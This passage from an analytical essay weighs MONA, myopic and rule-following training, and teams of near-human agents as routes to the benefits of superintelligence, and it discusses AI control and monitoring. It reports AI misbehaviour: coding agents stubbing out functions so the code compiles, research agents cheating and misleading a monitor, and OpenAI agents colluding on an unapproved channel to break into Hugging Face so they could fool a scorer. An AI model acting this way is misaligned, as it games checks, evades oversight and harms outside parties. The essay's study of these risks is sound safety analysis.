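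They can also make the steps smaller. Each should be too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm before the next check. That may be easy when an agent fills in one form at a time, but a system with superhuman skill at persuasion might need only one message to do such harm. Farquhar and colleagues admit they don't know how small the steps would have to be for a strongly superhuman agent.

Developers may be tempted to lengthen the horizon to improve performance. In one version, the agent counts the rewards from several steps and relies on the overseer's approval for everything after that. Unlike a discount factor, this gives rewards beyond the cut-off no direct weight. But the cut-off moves forward at every step, so the agent's next choice will take in rewards one step later. If the agent considers its future choices, those later rewards can indirectly affect what it does now. Farquhar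 and colleagues think this is probably less dangerous than ordinary training, but they can't predict its effects.

The theorem also doesn't remove the agent's reason to influence the overseer's current opinion. An agent that can explain its proposal may learn which explanations win approval, whether or not they are true. Kumar and Garrabrant described the same problem with their transport designer, whose skill at pleasing engineers made the engineers' approval less informative.

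Overseers would also reject some good plans. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a brilliant move against Lee Sedol, the 37th of their second game, that top players at first took for a blunder. A human overseer would have scored it badly, so an agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it.

MONA gives up surprising strategies, both good and deceptive. In Go this only hurts performance, because the rules define winning exactly and a surprising move can't fake a win. But when a company tells an agent to raise profits, a baffling strategy might be a brilliant idea or a way to make the accounts look good, and the company may not be able to tell which.

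The size of this loss depends on the job. A chemist who can't see why a molecule should work may still approve a cheap laboratory test of it, so an agent trained with MONA could still propose surprising drugs. It couldn't learn long series of actions that nobody could see the point of, but medicine can probably do without most of those. The loss seems greater for research on AI safety, where the most valuable step might look pointless to every overseer and no quick test could show whether they were right.

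MONA therefore has an alignment tax even when it works, because an agent trained without it will usually earn more measured reward. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for existing systems because they thought developers could still find and correct most reward hacking, but they expected this to become harder as agents improved. They compared training an agent against a weak monitor to using a weak antibiotic, because the training removes only the bad behaviour that the monitor can detect.

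### Does short-sighted training produce short-sighted thinking?

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training does not inherently affect whether an agent makes dangerous long-term plans. If an overseer approves actions according to their long-term value, an agent needs to work out that value to win approval, and planning is a good way to do it.

He supported this with a piece of algebra. Let M(*s*, *a*) be the approval for taking action *a* in situation *s*. There is always a reward function that would lead an ordinary, far-sighted agent to value actions in exactly the same way:

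R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = M(*s*, *a*) − γ × max M(*s*′, *a*′),

where *s*′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. Suppose an agent can walk to a shop and then buy medicine, that having the medicine is worth 10, and that γ is 0.9. A far-sighted overseer gives 9 points of approval for walking to the shop and 10 for buying the medicine. The formula turns these into a reward of 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 for the walk and 10 for the purchase. That is how a developer would normally reward the job, and the best behaviour is the same under both schemes.

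Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, accepted that myopic training was unlikely to produce myopic thinking, but still defended it. He argued that a small mistake in a reward function can make a disastrous plan score highest, whereas a small mistake in approval rarely does, because the overseer would have to approve of the steps that lead to the disaster. He gave the example of a boat in a racing game that earned points by driving in circles and never finished the race, which nobody watching would have approved of.

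Ngo replied that to train a very capable agent, an overseer would have to predict outcomes in detail, which would expose him to manipulation. He imagined an agent that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to make it a bestseller full of pro-AI propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer predicts the rest of the book, and the predicted propaganda influences him to give the paragraph a higher score. That score reinforces the agent's plan to manipulate him. Ngo argued that an overseer who can't predict the book in that much detail also can't train an agent to build a rocket, because he would have to know months ahead which nuts and bolts it will need.

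This seems a serious problem if the overseer is an AI that can forecast a whole book, but less serious if it is a person, who will judge the paragraph from a rough idea of where the story is going. But a person with only a rough idea of where a project is going can't supervise the most ambitious ones. Ngo's argument is therefore better evidence of a limit on what MONA could deliver than evidence that MONA would be unsafe on ordinary jobs.

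Language models provide some evidence about the link between short-sighted training and planning. In pretraining, the text that follows each word is fixed, so a model can't improve its later scores by choosing a convenient word now. Pretraining isn't perfectly short-sighted, because it can adjust the model's internal computation on one word to help it predict later ones, but it doesn't reward the model for the effects of what it writes.

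Models trained this way still learn to look ahead. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) define planning as having an internal representation of a later word that leads the model to write that word and to prepare for it. For instance, a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" before it rather than "a". They found that this ability grew with size in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When the models completed rhyming couplets, they often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

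Researchers can easily mistake information inside a model for a plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes what they can detect in the model from what the model uses. They might be able to read a coming rhyme from the model's internal activity even though that information has no effect on what the model writes next. To find out whether it has an effect, they have to change the activity and see whether the words change too. The paper cites a 2025 study that found signs of a plan in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the line break.

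How far ahead a model plans seems to depend on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models planned mainly for the next few words if their task was to produce text that followed a set of grammar rules. Models that had to find a path through a network planned much further ahead, even when they were trained only to predict the next item. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) reports that signs of planning in a Llama model and a Qwen model weakened sharply with distance but grew stronger as the models wrote more.

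So Ngo is right that training that rewards only the next step can still produce a system that plans. But the plans in these studies cover only a line of verse or a route through a network, and planning that far ahead doesn't imply that a model wants anything to happen next month. The studies probably understate how far ahead current systems can think, though, because they exclude the plans a model writes down before it acts, which can be much longer.

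The MONA experiments don't test whether myopic training gives a model myopic goals. Most agents begin as pretrained language models, whose training text describes many people with long-term ambitions. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model with a particular "character" may carry out multi-step hacks that its later training never encouraged. MONA can avoid strengthening such a character, but nobody has shown that it would remove one.

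### Rules instead of results

An agent could also lack long-term motives because it doesn't choose its actions for their results at all. Carlsmith mentions agents with "non-consequentialist" motives as another possible route to the benefits of superintelligence. Such an agent might follow rules about its own conduct, like a doctor who won't lie to a patient even when a lie would do some good.

A rule and a goal can be worded almost identically and still lead an agent to act very differently. Suppose a company has an agent that keeps its accounts. If the agent follows the rule "never enter a false record", it won't enter one even when doing so today would prevent ten tomorrow. If its goal is to have as few false records as possible, it will enter that one, and it might also have reason to take over other companies' accounts. The goal also gives it a reason to avoid being switched off, since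 somebody else might keep worse records. An agent following the rule has no such reason, because it can't break the rule while it is switched off.

Giving an agent rules has an advantage over giving it a short horizon, because an agent that follows rules can work on a long project. It could manage a seven-year drug trial by following the protocol every day, without wanting the drug to succeed so much that it would tamper with the results.

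But most rules only exclude actions, so the agent needs some other way to choose among those that remain. If it chooses according to a long-term goal, it will look for plans that serve the goal without breaking any rule. A rule against false records wouldn't stop it from buying up computers. Developers could write rules that specify what to do in every situation, but the result would be an ordinary program that would never discover anything they hadn't thought of. They could also tell the agent to take only steps that a careful overseer would approve of, but this is Christiano's proposal again, and it still depends on what the overseer can understand.

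It is also hard to train an agent to follow a rule for its own sake. An agent that has never entered a false record might be following the rule, or it might want accurate records everywhere, or expect its developers to correct it if they caught it cheating. These motives lead to the same behaviour in most situations. Developers can try to distinguish them with tests, such as one in which a single false record would prevent ten others. An agent that refuses to make the entry probably isn't trying to minimise false records, unless it has recognised the test. But the motive matters most when an agent has a real chance to take power, and developers can't safely give it that chance to see what it does.

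## Could many fast, near-human agents do the work of a superintelligence?

The remaining route is a large team of fast, near-human agents. They could plan, pursue goals and work on anything, so they would avoid most of the gaps that the other restrictions leave. But they would rarely have an idea that no good human researcher could have had, so the value of this route depends on how often the main benefits require such ideas.

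### Faster, more numerous or better

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could far outperform people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is made up of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, somewhat as people are smarter than other animals.

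A large team of fast, near-human agents would have speed and numbers, but not a superintelligence's higher quality of thought. An agent running at 10,000 times human speed would do a year of thinking in 53 minutes, but only at the level of a good professional.

In Yudkowsky's example from the years before AlphaGo, numbers would have helped Microsoft or Brazil little at Go because the game depends on the quality of play. A crowd of ordinary players may well suggest the brilliant move, but they can't recognize it. Carlsmith points out that a company is a poor stand-in for a team of AIs, since AIs can think much faster than a human brain and are easy to copy. Extra thinking time does help at Go, though a player who misjudges a position may keep misjudging it.

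Using many agents helps far more when people can recognise success. Suppose each attempt at a proof has 1 chance in 1,000 of working, the attempts are independent, and a computer can check every proof. Then 5,000 attempts have a 99.3 per cent chance of producing at least one proof that works. But if the proof depends on an idea so far beyond the agents that each attempt has 1 chance in a billion, 5,000 attempts have only 1 chance in 200,000. A task needs smarter agents, rather than more of them, when near-human agents would almost never produce the answer or wouldn't recognise it if they did.

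Even if a team of near-human agents fell short in some field, it might still be able to build a narrow system that excelled there. The people who built AlphaGo could not have beaten Lee Sedol themselves, but their system did. Bostrom similarly thought that each of his three kinds of superintelligence could eventually build the other two. However, the team could also build a superintelligent agent, which is what using near-human agents was meant to avoid.

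Some researchers would count a good enough team of agents as a superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) describes superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of people, and lists huge collectives of agents as one of four ways to reach it. Carlsmith's standard is higher, because a team would have to be far better than the best expert even at tasks that committees do badly, such as Go.

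### What more copies can and can't speed up

Some steps in a project have to wait for earlier ones. Let *s* be the share of the work that people or agents must do in sequence, *N* the number of copies, and *v* how many times faster than a person each copy thinks. If the rest of the work divides perfectly, the team finishes

*v* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

times sooner than one person would. When *v* is 1, this is what computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If 10 per cent of a project has to happen in sequence, 1,000 copies at human speed finish it 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), or about 9.9, times sooner. A million copies would still not reach 10. If each of the 1,000 copies also thinks 50 times faster, the total is about 496.

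| Share done in sequence | 1,000 copies at human speed | 1,000 copies at 50 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91 | 4,550 |
| 10% | 9.9 | 496 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 100 |

Making agents faster helps more than adding copies because it shortens every step. Twenty copies at 50 times human speed do as much thinking per day as 1,000 copies at human speed. But on the project that is 10 per cent sequential, the 20 fast copies finish 345 times as fast as one person, while the 1,000 slower copies finish only 9.9 times as fast.

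The formula also leaves out the time agents spend telling one another what they have done. A team of 1,000 agents contains 499,500 pairs, so it can't rely on every agent talking to every other agent.

Using faster agents, or more of them, doesn't shorten an experiment that takes a fixed time. Suppose a safety project needs 100 days of thinking and 10 days of training runs, each depending on the last. At 496 times human speed, the thinking takes about five hours, but the training runs still take 10 days. The project therefore takes just over 10 days instead of 110, which is about 11 times faster. Fast thinking saves little time on a cure for the same reason.

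The number of copies may soon matter less than these limits. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a given AI job is falling at least fourfold each year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. They warn that better models may need much more computing, which would offset some of the saving.

### Splitting a question into parts that people can check

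If a team can recognise a good answer only when it is small, it needs a way to build big answers from small ones. Paul Christiano, who proposed the approval-directed agent, also proposed a method for this, called iterated amplification.

1. A person receives a question that is too hard for her AI assistant. She divides it into easier questions and gives each to a copy of the assistant.
2. She checks the answers and combines them. With her assistants' help, she can answer harder questions than one assistant could.
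3. Developers train a new assistant to give, in one step, the answers that the whole group gave.
4. They replace the old assistants with copies of the new one and start again.

Suppose the first assistant can answer questions that would take a person an hour, and each round multiplies that time by ten. After four rounds, the assistant could answer questions that would take a person 10,000 hours, or about five working years. A person would produce every training answer by combining a few smaller ones, so nobody would have to judge five years of work at once.

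The proposal assumes that hard questions can be split into parts that make sense on their own, and that small errors don't build up from round to round. In 2018 Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei tested the procedure in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. They used five simple computing problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network, and a short program did the job of the person who divides the questions. The trained system learnt to solve the problems without seeing the correct answers to the hard ones. This shows that the procedure can work, but the researchers already knew a good way to split each problem.

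Work in ordinary language is harder to split into parts. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had a model summarise short passages of a book, then summarise those summaries, until one was left. People could judge each small summary without reading the whole book. Readers who knew the book rated about 5 per cent of the final summaries as highly as a typical human one. Many of the others were more like lists of events, as you would expect when the model never reads a remark in chapter 2 alongside the ending it explains.

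Splitting a task among many agents works very well when each step has a definite answer. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Elliot Meyerson and colleagues tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs. Their version had 20 discs and took 1,048,575 moves. They asked a small language model about each move separately, several times, and used the answer that got clearly more votes than any other. The system made every move correctly. But the researchers had supplied the method for solving the puzzle, so the agents only had to carry it out.

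Checking every part can still let a bad answer through. Beth Barnes and Christiano found this in debate experiments where two people argued for opposite answers before a judge who knew less than they did. A dishonest debater could give a long argument with a mistake somewhere in it, and the honest one often couldn't say where. If an argument has 100 steps and each looks 99 per cent certain, the chance that all are right is about 37 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. The judge could examine any step, find nothing wrong, and accept a conclusion that is probably false.

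### A million lines of code in eleven days

In 2026, teams of AI agents split up the work of rewriting Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines in a programming language called Zig, and its creator wanted it in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors automatically. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The agents took 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000.

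Claude did the work in about 50 workflows, with up to 64 copies running at once. In a typical workflow, one copy translated a file or fixed an error. Two others saw only the change, so they couldn't be swayed by the first copy's reasoning. They assumed the change was wrong and looked for reasons why. A fourth copy made the corrections.

At their fastest, the agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute. At that rate, the new version's million or so lines would take about 13 hours, but none of the code worked at first. The agents spent most of the remaining time fixing about 16,000 compiler errors and then failed tests. They couldn't start testing until the program ran, so these two steps had to happen in sequence. Slow disks on the rented computer also delayed them.

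One engineer, Sumner, supervised the agents. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, tried the procedure on three files before using it on all 1,448, and then watched the output for most of the 11 days. At first, agents that shared a copy of the code ran commands that wrecked each other's work. Later, when he asked them to get everything to compile, they replaced faulty functions with empty ones, a simple form of reward hacking. Sumner dealt with it by giving the reviewers a stricter rule.

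Sumner also measured the results himself, and he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. But the main test was Bun's existing collection of tests, which he had not designed for the rewrite. It makes over a million separate checks, and the new version passed it on every type of computer without anyone removing a test. Users or developers later found 19 faults that the old version didn't have, all since fixed. The programmer Willison (2026) looked inside his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, and found the names of 563 Rust files, which supports Sumner's claim that the new version is in everyday use.

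The project finished about 33 times faster than the estimate for three engineers, but few projects are as easy to divide and check. The agents could compare every file with a working original, and nobody had to decide what the program should do.

### Safety research with a score to beat

Anthropic's test of "automated alignment researchers" gave agents more freedom, because they had to devise the method as well as carry it out. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten kinds of bad behaviour that public tests can measure, such as deception, flattery and reward hacking. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small language model.

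Four other agents first surveyed the existing research. Each of the five then proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it, and waited for a monitor to approve the code. It trained the model for about half an hour, got a score, and shared the result with the rest of the five on a forum. The five repeated these steps for up to 48 hours.

Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the model's starting result and a perfect one. A method that raises a model's result from 60 per cent to 80 closes half the gap. They combined the scores from three to five tests using the geometric mean, which, for the same ordinary average, is higher when progress is even across tests. Closing 64 per cent of one gap and 4 per cent of another gives a combined score of 16 per cent, although the ordinary average is 34. They threw out any method that clearly made the model worse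 at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions.

The agents improved the model on all ten behaviours. For each behaviour, the top method also did better than no treatment on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight safety researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers had to submit their ideas without testing them, and because the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. But an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour, so the agents could still have been much cheaper in a less favourable comparison.

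People did an important part of the work before the agents started by choosing the behaviours, selecting and checking the tests, and writing the rules. After that the agents needed no guidance, and starting them from a human researcher's idea did not improve their results. Anthropic's own researchers and their collaborators measured these results.

The monitors caught 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods, and none of those became a reported result. In most of them, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a better score by chance. In eight, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules.

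The experiment also casts doubt on how much a thousand copies of one model would add. The agents kept proposing similar methods. For flattery, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. The calculation about 5,000 attempts at a proof assumed that the attempts were independent, but if all 5,000 copies try the same approach first, they may amount to only a few independent attempts. Sharing results seemed to help, since agents with the forum closed 23.3 per cent of the gap and agents without it closed 17.1 per cent, but each figure comes from a single run. When a judge accepted only unusual proposals, the agents produced more original methods. In later, broader tests, one of these worked much better than the usual method and another worked worse.

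Another trial was closer to how companies might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for training data to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet's best solution used only about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72 per cent for the version that Anthropic released after full safety training. A model can do well on these behaviours and still have faults that the audit doesn't cover.

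### Research without a score

A month earlier, Claude Opus 4.8 had done much worse at research where there was no test for which idea was best. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling the "persona" a language model adopts, and the other was about detecting when a model's new data no longer resemble the data it learnt from. For each question, they gave an agent six days, $3,000 to spend on Claude, and further money for computing. The agent could delegate parts of the work to other agents. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the results.

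The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. They liked the surveys of earlier research and thought the agents' first ideas were similar to their own. But the agents dropped those ideas after small, weak experiments. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other tried and failed a few times to build a detector, then argued that no such detector could exist.

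More resources probably wouldn't have helped, since both agents left over half of their $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly told them that the papers weren't good enough, and identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, but never started over.

The agents needed little help with the practical work. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired most of the faults in their computers themselves. People stepped in to fix a bug in the scaffold, give the agents an extra day, and ask for a more readable draft.

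This evidence also has weaknesses. It comes from only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues point out that some of the project's leading researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The team reran one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result, although that agent spent its whole $3,000 in little more than two days. Developers have since released stronger models, and the team plans to test some of them.

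A larger team could make up for a low success rate, but its good papers might be hard to find. If one attempt in 100 produced a good paper, 300 independent attempts would have a 95 per cent chance of producing at least one, and the models would cost up to $900,000. Somebody would then have to find it among the 300. Experts took days to grade each paper, and nobody yet knows whether the AI reviewers could do it instead. The AI reviewers correctly rejected both papers, but they might have rejected a good one too.

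### Which safety research can people check?

The two studies used the same model, so its abilities can't explain the difference between them. Agents in the first study could tell from a number, within the hour, whether an idea had worked, while agents in the second had to decide for themselves what would count as progress.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* predicts this sort of difference. Carlsmith expects AI to match the top human experts first at experimental alignment research, where people have results to check, and only later at work closer to philosophy. He would therefore automate the experiments first and use the findings to make the harder questions easier. For example, a reliable way to detect lies inside a model would let researchers partly measure whether an AI would stay honest if it had real power.

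Chen and colleagues tested the easiest category, in which success means a higher score. The other study covered questions in ordinary science, where the checking went well. The human experts were confident in their verdicts, and the AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults. But neither study tested whether people can find one hidden flaw in an excellent paper, which is harder than rejecting a poor one. The studies also provide little evidence about philosophical questions, where Carlsmith expects the most trouble.

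His hope also depends on how long experiments take. Each method in Anthropic's experiment took half an hour to train, so five agents could do at most 480 runs in 48 hours. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a model has worked on its own for days. If each test took three days, 480 tests on the same five machines would take 288 days, no matter how fast the agents could think. Companies could buy more machines, but Chen and colleagues still expect safety to improve more slowly than general ability, because it is easier to find out whether a model has become more capable than whether it has become safer. They also point out that researchers can't build a test for a failure they haven't thought of.

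Near-human agents can probably already supply some of the transition benefits. They can cheaply find and compare large numbers of fixes for known faults. There is much weaker evidence that a team of them could discover an unknown danger or decide whether a system is safe enough to release.

### At what are the agents near-human?

No current AI model is a little better than a professional at everything, which is what the word "near-human" suggests. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Yet Kirgis and colleagues cite tests by the research group Epoch AI in which leading models failed to get better at a complicated board game after 30 tries, even though they could keep notes. Most people would learn something from that many tries. Carlsmith expects this unevenness to continue, with AIs becoming far better than people in some important fields before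 they are superintelligent overall.

The share of work that still needs people greatly affects how much a team of agents can do. Suppose agents do 90 per cent of a research project 496 times faster than a person, but people still have to make the judgements that take up the other 10 per cent. The project then finishes only 9.8 times sooner. If a new model could make those judgements at the same speed as the rest, the project would finish 496 times sooner. A modest improvement in an agent's weakest skill could therefore suddenly increase what a team achieves, and people who judged only by the team's past output might not expect it.

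An average of an agent's abilities would hide this, and would be even less useful as a measure of danger. Genewein and colleagues mention a run in which AI found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers. Each flaw could let an ordinary user take control of a machine. An agent that can do this work is far better than any human expert at one of the skills it would need to escape, even if it can't yet write an acceptable conference paper.

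## Are many near-human agents safer than one superintelligence?

An agent that can find hundreds of flaws in Linux but can't write an acceptable conference paper is dangerous, but people have some experience with that kind of danger, because employers have always had staff who were cleverer than their managers at some things. The safety case for near-human agents builds on that experience and consists of four claims.

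1. People can follow and check the work, because an agent only somewhat better than a skilled person mostly produces things that other skilled people can understand.
2. No single agent can outwit everyone. A copy that tried to escape would be up against thousands of people and other AIs of about its own ability.
3. Mistakes are smaller, since each agent can do only limited harm before somebody notices.
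4. Developers can test the agents on tasks whose answers they already know. They can't do this for work that is beyond any person.

A superintelligent agent would weaken or remove all four protections. But the claims describe one agent at a time, and this route to the benefits relies on thousands of agents, mostly copies of one model, running at many times human speed.

### What speed and numbers change

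A thousand agents working at 50 times human speed do as much in a day as 50,000 people. If checking the work takes a hundredth as long as doing it, a company using them still needs 500 full-time checkers. It could slow the agents to a pace that people can follow, but it would lose the speed that made them worth having. It could also check a random sample. Someone who reads 1 per cent of the work will soon notice a mistake the agents make every day, but will probably miss one they make only once.

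Rare mistakes also add up. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 1 task out of 10,000, a thousand agents that each finish 100 tasks a day will make about ten serious mistakes a day. If the agents are copies of one another, they can also make the same mistake at the same time. A bookkeeper who misunderstands a tax rule gets one firm's accounts wrong, but if every copy of an AI bookkeeper misunderstands it, thousands of firms will have the same error on the same day. But once developers find the misunderstanding in one copy, they can correct it in all of them, which no employer can do with people.

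The claim that no single agent can outwit everyone holds only if the others won't help it. Human conspirators find it hard to trust one another, partly because their interests differ. Copies of one model have had the same training and may well have the same aims, so a copy that considers breaking a rule has some reason to expect the others to go along.

### Ten reviewers with the same blind spot

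Companies will use AIs to check other AIs because there is too much work for people to check. Suppose ten reviewers each miss 10 per cent of faults. If they miss them independently, all ten will miss the same fault about once in ten billion cases. If the reviewers are identical, they may all miss the same 10 per cent, in which case ten reviewers catch no more faults than one.

Real copies are somewhere in between, because chance affects what each one notices. But even a small overlap in what they miss sharply limits how much extra reviewers can help. Suppose each of ten reviewers misses 10 per cent of faults. If 1 per cent of all faults lie in a blind spot they share, and they miss the others independently, about 1 fault in 100 will get past all ten, and another thousand reviewers wouldn't improve on that.

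The same problem arises when someone averages the agents' estimates. Let σ² be the variance of each estimate's error, which measures how widely the errors spread, and let ρ be the correlation between any two agents' errors. The variance of the average of *N* estimates is then

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*).

If the agents' errors are independent, the correlation between them, ρ, is 0, and averaging 100 estimates reduces the typical error to a tenth of a single agent's. If ρ is 0.25, averaging can't reduce the typical error by more than half, however many agents there are.

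In Anthropic's safety experiment, nearly all the methods the agents tried against flattery were of one kind, which gives some reason to expect agents to share habits of thought. A company can make its reviewers less alike by giving them different information, as Sumner did in the Bun rewrite, but this doesn't help with a fault that every copy learnt in training. Using models from different developers might help, although those models have probably learnt from much of the same text.

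### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of agents at OpenAI worked together against the company's wishes. OpenAI described this in a technical report. Three outside researchers also spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of them were from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research.

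OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly alone in a sealed environment, and told each to use a particular flaw to break into a practice program. It had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95 per cent of the agents that took part in the attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

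Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Stuck agents looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave messages for one another on a shared internal service. About 1,200 agents used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. They shared discoveries, handed out jobs and asked one another for permission before risky steps. An agent whose run was ending passed its notes to a newer one, which then organised the work of hundreds of others.

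On 11 July an agent found a way into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. About 700 agents joined the attack. They had administrator-level control over parts of the company's systems less than 13 hours after they first ran a command there. They also copied four private collections of code.

METR found that the agents hoped to learn from Hugging Face's data how the test's scoring software worked, so that they could fool it. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed that the software would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had got by cheating. Early accounts, such as one in Fortune (2026), had said that the agents were looking for the answers themselves. An AI classifier judged that learning how to fool the scorer was the main motive of about 60 out of 100 agents that joined in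 the busiest hour, and that finding solutions or other agents' records was the main motive of about 30, though the investigators didn't check its verdicts closely. OpenAI's scorer did not read the records, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting their answers.

They also tried to help one another, and some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores so that others could learn from the results. Many noted in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few asked whether it was ethical, but these doubts rarely stopped them. One agent refused to take part because the activity was malicious. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

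OpenAI did not stop the attack. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same time, and METR couldn't find out why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day and announced the break-in on 16 July. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring software flagged activity in the company's own systems, and a day later staff found evidence that the attackers had been OpenAI's agents. They shut down the tests, and on 25 July the company stopped all training and use of the research model.

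OpenAI says it could have acted sooner. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, and the staff on duty traced it to a hacking test but advised that the test could continue. A week later agents overloaded the shared service, and OpenAI discovered that they had taken control of it. The company took the service offline, fixed the weakness it had found, and restarted the tests on 7 July, four days before the attack began.

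Ending the agents' runs did not remove the keys and code they had left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different model found these and used them to regain administrator access.

### How much one incident can show

In the attack, one agent found the way in, another used it to take control of a server, and hundreds of others built on that. METR thinks the group achieved some things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, however long it ran. Having many agents also makes rare behaviour likely. If 1 agent in 10,000 would think of setting up a message board, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least one of 30,000 agents would think of it. The others would then only have to find the board.

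In other ways the agents fit the safety case fairly well. They misunderstood how OpenAI would score them, overwrote one another's work and drew confident conclusions from very little data. They also wrote down their plans. OpenAI found many attempts to deceive the scoring software but little sign of attempts to deceive people. During the period METR studied, the agents never found the general way of cheating they were looking for, and people eventually regained control. A superintelligent agent would presumably have made fewer mistakes and might not have left a readable record.

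A single incident shows that something can happen, but not how often. OpenAI had asked these agents to hack, and they went wrong in choosing the target. They had impossible tasks, reduced safeguards and, in some cases, days to work. Those on the board were also a small share of all the agents OpenAI launched, and many had gone there to cheat. The 90 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence of how an AI bookkeeper would behave.

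Ordinary safeguards would probably have helped. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the models were as much as 100 times less likely to break into outside systems when they ran with the same software and instructions as the company's public products. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI ran the tests itself, after the event. A company that makes each agent 100 times less likely to misbehave but runs 100 times as many agents can expect as many incidents as before.

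The causes are more worrying for this route. OpenAI had trained its models to persist with hard tasks and to work with other agents through an approved tool. It found that some agents had also earned reward during training by cheating, tampering with their surroundings, or communicating through unapproved channels. Over the training runs behind the research model, the cheating and tampering became more common, and the unapproved communication became more serious. Developers can't simply remove persistence and teamwork, because a useful team of near-human agents needs both.

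The investigation's three researchers also had trouble checking what the agents had done. They had more than a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they gave much of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These copies wrote over a thousand pages, made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, a copy failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. A second copy reviewed the same case and said the first might have made it sound too serious. METR couldn't rule out that some of the copies had lied, but says the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without them.

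This is only suggestive evidence of shared errors, because nobody gave the same records to an unrelated model for comparison. METR's findings are also limited because OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details from the published version. OpenAI didn't pay METR, but it provided about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the analysis.

### Abilities that belong to the group

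Developers usually test one model at a time. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could miss the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. The paper suggests that it may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which has general ability on its own.

In their example, one agent takes on a financial report and divides up the work. A second searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth runs the calculations. None of them could have produced the report alone. Tomašev and colleagues expect such networks to spread because a firm will rarely pay for the most capable model when a cheaper specialist can do the job. People may be part of the network too. If the agents set the goals and only hire people for particular tasks, the network is still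 in charge.

A network of near-human agents could become generally capable without anyone noticing. A better program for dividing up work could suddenly raise the group's ability while each agent's test scores stayed the same. Tomašev and colleagues suggest measuring the hardest tasks that groups can do but their members can't, and watching for lasting clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

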